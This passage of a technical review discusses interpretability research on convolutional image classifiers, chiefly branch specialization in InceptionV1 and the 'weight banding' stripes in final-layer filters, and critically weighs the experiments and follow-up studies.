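If frequency is the second division, as the SVD suggested, a network with more than two branches should separate its filters by frequency as well as by color. "Branch Specialization" tests this with a small ImageNet model whose first layer is split into four branches. One branch contained high-frequency black-and-white filters, another mostly medium-frequency black-and-white filters, another medium-frequency color filters, and the last low-frequency color filters. This gives the idea some support, though it rests on one network and a judgment by eye. All of the evidence for structure without branches also comes from the first two layers. The article doesn't apply the same analysis to curves or other later features, so its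 general claim goes well beyond its evidence.

### Features instead of neurons

All of these counts are based on the assumption that neurons are the units that specialize. With superposition, a feature could be spread over several branches even when the individual neurons appear to be sorted by branch. Sparse autoencoders have made it possible to check whether this happens.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, first trained an autoencoder on only the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, assuming that each feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. The autoencoder revealed new curve detectors at orientations where the known family of neurons had gaps. It also split up one of the "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations. The main parts were two single curve detectors and a double one that shrank as Gorton made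 the autoencoder sparser. The count of 30 curve-related neurons includes double curve neurons, so it is not quite a count of features.

Gorton then trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together and found that the assumption was wrong. Some features had almost no weight in the 5x5 branch, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. The most specialized features had about 80% of their positive weights in the 5x5 branch, and none lay entirely within it. Still, the features concentrated there were disproportionately curve detectors, so the main finding for this layer holds in a weaker form. In preliminary experiments on later layers, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, while in mixed5b only a small fraction of features were concentrated in the 5x5 branch.

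Bozoukov extended this approach in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, using autoencoders that each cover a whole layer, from mixed4a to mixed4e, and describe each activation with 32 active features. The 5x5 branch of mixed4a again seemed to specialize in complex shapes. From mixed4b onward, the 5x5 branches mostly had animal features, first for particular poses and positions and in later layers for particular species. Color features in mixed4d were largely in the 1x1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit from left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, through an animal detector in mixed4c, to dog fur and legs in mixed4d. The 5x5 branch contributed most at each step, which suggests specialization can carry over from block to block even though the branches rejoin in between.

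In mixed4d, animal features had shares of about 0.4 to 0.6 in the 5x5 branch, which Bozoukov took to mean that the branch represents most of them. The paper gives no baseline. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 neurons, so a random direction would have on average about 12% of its squared length there. But the shares appear to be fractions of a feature's length, not of its squared length, and on that scale the random value is √0.12, or about 0.35. If so, a share of 0.4 is barely above chance. A share of 0.6 corresponds to 36% of the squared length, three times the random value, so the feature is concentrated in the branch, though most of it is still in other branches.

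The same correction hardly affects Gorton's best examples. The 5x5 branch of mixed3b has a fifth of the layer's neurons, so the value expected by chance is 20% or 45%, depending on the scale, and 80% is far above both. I therefore consider the curves in mixed3b much stronger evidence than the animals in mixed4d.

### When does separation lead to specialization?

The causes of branch specialization are hard to study in InceptionV1, because its branches differ in size and filters and nobody knows in advance which features it should learn. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built much simpler networks in which they controlled these factors. Each network had two modules and was given two handwritten digits. It had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. If each module received one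 digit, it could in principle recognize that digit and send the other module only whether it was odd or even.

Even here, the modules specialized strongly only when they were almost completely separate. With 25 neurons per module and about a ninth of the possible connections between modules, they specialized only weakly, although a standard measure of modularity was 0.4 out of a maximum of 0.5. Strong specialization also disappeared when the two digits were highly correlated, since knowing one then revealed much of the other.

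InceptionV1's branches aren't connected to each other within a block, but they all receive the same input. When Béna and Goodman gave both digits to both modules, specialization was weaker overall and depended mainly on module size. It appeared when a module became too small to recognize both digits. This may be why small branches show the clearest specialization in InceptionV1. Voss and colleagues gave a more modest explanation, that a pattern is easier to see in a small branch because it holds only a few kinds of features. Both explanations could be true. The digit networks were tiny and recurrent, with only two modules, so these results only suggest what might matter in an image classifier.

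Neither Voss and colleagues nor the two autoencoder studies disabled a branch to find out which abilities the network would lose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution from language models. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections and looked specialized, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, which the paper calls "phantom specialization". The same method did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules. Curve detectors have much better support than these circuits did, since researchers have tested what they respond to, but the roles of whole branches are still inferred mostly from appearance.

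### The comparison with the brain

*Branch Specialization* compares branches to brain regions, though its authors stress that they are not neuroscientists. Patrick Mineault, who commented on a draft, suggested one parallel. In V2, an area of the primate visual cortex, one type of stripe is sensitive to orientation or brightness and another contains color-selective neurons, much like the two halves of AlexNet.

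In a comment included in the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes point to the brain's two main visual pathways. The ventral stream identifies objects, and the dorsal stream represents where they are. Many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions to specialize. Nolan and Hawes were struck that branches specialize without them. If the brain works similarly, the important step in development may be whatever first separates the pathways.

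Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*. They trained a network with two identical pathways on videos to predict its own internal representation of what came next. They compared each pathway with recordings from five visual areas in mice by checking whether pairs of video clips that produced similar activity in one also did so in the other. One pathway came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the most dorsal area. The ventral-like pathway was better for recognizing objects, and the dorsal-like one for judging the direction of moving dots. A network with a single pathway became mostly ventral-like, even though it had more parameters (435,000 against 285,000) and predicted about equally well.

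So identical pathways can specialize differently without separate instructions, as Nolan and Hawes suggested. But when Bakhtiari and colleagues trained the same two-pathway network to label the actions in the videos, both pathways became ventral-like. Specialization therefore depended on the training task as well as on having separate pathways. The division between ventral and dorsal areas is also less clear in mice than in primates, and the study tested only one predictive task.

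When pathways are identical, nothing determines in advance which one takes which role. The roles of AlexNet's two GPUs could swap between training runs, whereas the brain's pathways keep the same roles. In a later conference abstract, Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) reported that they could set the roles by training one pathway to estimate self-motion through a scene before training both together. A small early difference like this could also come from development in an animal, or from filter size in InceptionV1.

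## "Weight Banding": stripes in the last layer's weights

Ludwig Schubert, one of the thread's regular authors, found weight banding by accident and thought it was a bug. Most layers of InceptionV1 show varied patterns in the color diagrams from *Visualizing Weights*, but in the last convolutional layer, neuron after neuron has horizontal stripes. No individual weight was unusual, but the uniformity of the whole layer looked like an error.

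*Weight Banding* reports similar stripes in the last convolutional layers of ResNet50 and VGG19, two other widely used image classifiers, but none in AlexNet. In a filter with horizontal stripes, the weights stay about the same from left to right but change from top to bottom, so the neuron's response depends strongly on which features are above others and hardly at all on their horizontal arrangement. Some stripes are less regular, with extra weight in the middle of the central band. The largest filters in InceptionV1's last block span five of the grid's seven rows, so a neuron there can compare parts of a photograph that are far apart.

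### How stripes could preserve vertical order

Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes preserve spatial information that global average pooling would otherwise erase. If one channel detects sky and another detects grass, pooling gives the same two numbers whether the sky is above the grass or below it.

A neuron can record the order before the averaging. Suppose the grid is a single column of five rows. Image A has sky in row 2 and grass in row 4, and image B has them the other way around. At each row, a filter adds 1 if there is sky in the row above and 1 if there is grass in the row below.

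| Row | A: total | A: subtract 1, then ReLU | B: total | B: subtract 1, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

The totals have the same average because each image has one patch of sky and one of grass. But the two counts fall on the same row only in image A. Subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU leaves a positive value on that row and reduces the isolated matches in image B to zero, so the averages now differ. Moving both patches in image A down a row would leave its average at 1/5, so this filter preserves the patches' relative order but not their absolute height.

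In a real photograph, sky and grass extend sideways, and it doesn't much matter which bit of sky is above which bit of grass. A wider version of the filter can therefore use the same weights across each row. Its diagram would have a stripe for sky at the top and a stripe for grass at the bottom.

### Rotating the photographs and removing the pooling

To find out what causes banding, Petrov and colleagues built a simpler network in which they could change one thing at a time. It has six groups of convolutions separated by pooling layers. Global average pooling reduces the output of the last convolutional layer to 512 numbers, and a fully connected layer turns these into 1,001 outputs. They trained the network on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. It reliably developed bands in its last convolutional layer, and usually in the two layers before that.

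"Weight Banding" rotates every photograph by 90 degrees to rule out a bug or a numerical problem. The bands become vertical. This is the most convincing result in the article, because a software fault would probably have left them horizontal.

The researchers also removed the global average pooling, so the fully connected layer received all 49 positions separately, and the bands disappeared. The change increased the fully connected layer from 512,512 weights to 25,113,088, and the network overfit its training images. *Weight Banding* still calls the result "pretty strong evidence" that aggressive pooling after the last convolutions causes banding.

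In another version, they averaged across each row but kept the seven rows separate. This gave the fully connected layer information about vertical position but not horizontal position. The last layer, 5b, lost its bands, as the hypothesis predicts. But to the researchers' surprise, clear bands appeared in the layer before it, 5a. Since the unmodified network usually had bands there too, they may just have stayed in 5a. The hypothesis still doesn't explain why 5a would need them when the fully connected layer can compare the rows.

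The banding remained after several other changes to the architecture. Petrov and colleagues then trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch with the two changes that had clearly affected it. Rotation turned the bands in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated them in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19's weights looked much the same as before.

### How strong is the causal claim?

*Weight Banding* has better causal evidence than *Branch Specialization* because it changed the suspected cause and retrained the networks. But removing the pooling also adds 25 million weights at the end of the network, besides giving it access to position. The network may memorize its training images in those extra weights, and the bands could have disappeared because the last convolutional layer had less to learn.

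The version that kept the rows separate partly answers this objection. It multiplied the weights in the fully connected layer by only 7, to about 3.6 million, and 5b still lost its bands. A closer control would average down each column instead. That network would have the same number of weights, but its fully connected layer would receive information about only the horizontal position. If access to vertical position is what removes the bands, 5b should keep its horizontal bands in this network.

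VGG19 is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes the network as having five max-pooling layers, each of which keeps the largest value in every 2x2 window, followed by three fully connected layers. The last max-pooling layer reduces a 14x14 grid to 7x7, and the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 49 positions. The original VGG19 therefore has no global average pooling during training.

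VGG19 is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, whichever version of the network Petrov and colleagues started from. *Weight Banding* labels its modified VGG19 "global average pooling layer removed", but the original design has no such layer. If they used the original design, they removed only a 2x2 max pooling, so it isn't surprising that the bands stayed. But then the unmodified network had bands even though its fully connected layers already had access to vertical position. If they had instead added global average pooling to VGG19, removing it should have eliminated the bands, and it didn't.

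The article also seems to be wrong that AlexNet lacks bands because it has no pooling before its fully connected layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe five convolutional layers, some followed by max pooling, and then three fully connected layers. In the standard version, max pooling follows the fifth convolution. AlexNet and VGG19 therefore end in much the same way, yet only VGG19 has bands. VGG19 is far deeper, with 16 convolutional layers, so depth or the accumulated effect of several pooling layers may matter more than how the network ends. AlexNet does use vertical position, since the weights of its first fully connected layer vary strongly with it.

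Another weakness is that nearly all the evidence is pictures that readers have to judge by eye. The closest the article comes to a measurement is an interactive figure that clusters the weights from all the experiments. Any 3x3 filter is a weighted sum of nine basic patterns, three of which do not vary from left to right. A simple measure of striping would be the share of the filter's sum of squared weights that comes from these three patterns, which would be about a third in random filters and 100% in a perfectly striped one.

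*The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) applies this kind of decomposition to VGG16 and ResNet50. Before training, the total was spread evenly over all nine patterns. After training on ImageNet, most of it was in the constant pattern and the simple gradients. This result combines horizontal and vertical gradients, so it is not evidence of banding. Comparing the two directions layer by layer would test for banding directly.

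### Mirrored training images

The training of image classifiers may also help explain why the filters ignore horizontal position. People commonly flip training photographs from left to right at random, as Simonyan and Zisserman did, so the network has to give a photograph and its mirror image the same label.

*Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that if all of a network's filters have left-right symmetry and the network ends in global pooling, it gives a photograph and its mirror image exactly the same scores. A symmetric filter turns a mirrored input into a mirrored output, and averaging over all positions then removes the difference. Horizontal stripes have this symmetry, as do stripes with extra weight in the middle.

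The rotation experiment may not rule out this explanation. If the researchers mirrored the photographs before rotating them, the direction of mirroring rotated too. But mirroring cannot be the whole cause, because Krizhevsky and colleagues also used it for AlexNet, which has no bands. A network can also handle mirror images without each filter being symmetric. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) found that flipping the 128 filters in the second layer of a small VGG network trained with mirrored images gave roughly the same set of filters in a different order, so many filters had mirror-image partners. Training Petrov and colleagues' simplified network without mirrored images would show how much mirroring contributes.

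The closest recent work, *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge et al., 2025), averaged all the filters in each layer. The mean filter tended to be symmetric about its center in several families of networks and on several sets of images. But averaging can hide banding, because if one neuron responds to sky above and another to sky below, their stripes cancel in the mean.

### Position information after pooling

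It is easier to test whether position information can survive global average pooling at all. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small CIFAR-10 image in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the cell, with global average pooling as its last step. The network was right every time on a 7x7 grid.

A second network randomly shuffled the channels after the averaging, before a final layer produced the answer. Accuracy fell to 21.4%, compared with about 2% for guessing. The position was therefore mostly encoded in which channels were active. When the task was to recognize what the small image showed, shuffling reduced accuracy much less, from 82.1% to 69.9%.

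These networks were trained to output locations, which ordinary classifiers are not. But Islam and colleagues also froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, trained only a new 1x1 convolution before the average pooling, and could still recover the location. So a network trained only to classify photographs retains position information that can pass through pooling, at least when a layer is trained to extract it.

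None of this shows that stripes carry the information. Islam and colleagues studied absolute position and explicitly set aside relative position, the kind the sky-and-grass filter preserves. They also found that networks can encode horizontal position. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, they ranked channels by how much their average activation changed when the image was mirrored. Disabling the top 500 of 2,048 channels lowered the network's score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while disabling 500 random ones lowered it only to 70.5%. Horizontal stripes probably didn't preserve left-right position in that network, so there are probably other ways to get position through pooling.

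### Repeated filters in the last layers

If every neuron in a layer has stripes, the layer's filters should be unusually similar. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, measured the diversity of more than 1.4 billion 3x3 filters from 647 trained networks. For each layer, they found the main patterns in which its filters vary and computed

H = −Σ a[r] · log₁₀ a[r]

where a[r] is the share of the variance that pattern r explains. H is 0 if a single pattern explains everything and about 0.95 if all nine possible patterns matter equally. On average it fell from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, and filters in the last tenth of a network's depth differed most from the rest.

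Perfectly striped filters vary only from row to row, so three patterns can describe them and H cannot exceed log₁₀ 3, about 0.48. The late layers are close to that value. But any other set of three patterns would give the same limit, so the agreement is only weak evidence of banding. Gavrikov and Keuper cite *Weight Banding* with the rest of the Circuits thread but do not test its hypothesis. They mainly associate low diversity with networks larger than their task requires.

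*The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) reports a similar collapse in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, where the last layer's filters repeated a few patterns. The paper also describes networks whose 3x3 filters keep their random starting values throughout training. On ImageNet, such networks with a 1x1 convolution after each 3x3 one, including ResNet50, lost only about 3 to 8 percentage points of accuracy. The 1x1 convolution can combine random filters into useful ones. It would be interesting to see whether the combined filters in the last layer have stripes, which would mean that training had recreated the bands without changing the 3x3 filters.

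No study published by late 2026 appears to have tested directly whether the stripes carry vertical order through pooling. One way to test this without retraining is to measure a trained network's accuracy after flipping all the last layer's filters left to right, and again after flipping them top to bottom instead. With striped filters, the left-to-right flip should make little difference. If the network relies on vertical order in this layer, the top-to-bottom flip should do much more damage. The test would show whether the network uses the stripes, but not whether pooling causes them.

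### Using interpretability to design networks

Petrov and colleagues thought that a real understanding of neural networks should help people design better ones. Zeiler and Fergus had emphasized this goal in early work, but in 2021 Petrov and colleagues were unsure whether anyone had achieved a significant success. They saw this as a sign of serious limitations in their own work and perhaps also a missed opportunity, because they thought interpretability would probably get more attention from other researchers if it helped improve networks.

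"Weight Banding" treats banding as the right kind of finding for this purpose, since it links a design choice to a visible pattern in the weights. But the article makes no recommendation and leaves open whether banding is good or bad. The stripes seem to encode something useful about photographs, but if spatial information could reach the classifier more efficiently, the channels might be free to represent relationships between features instead.

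*Wise-SrNet* (2021) proposes a replacement for global average pooling that is meant to retain spatial information. It argues that averaging lowers accuracy, and lowers it more when the final grid is larger, because averaging 256 values removes more information than averaging 49. Whether average pooling lowers accuracy evidently depends on what it is compared with, since InceptionV1 became more accurate when pooling replaced its fully connected layers. But the argument suggests another test of the banding hypothesis: if stripes compensate for what pooling removes, they should be stronger in networks that average over a larger final grid, and weaker in networks with a replacement that preserves position.
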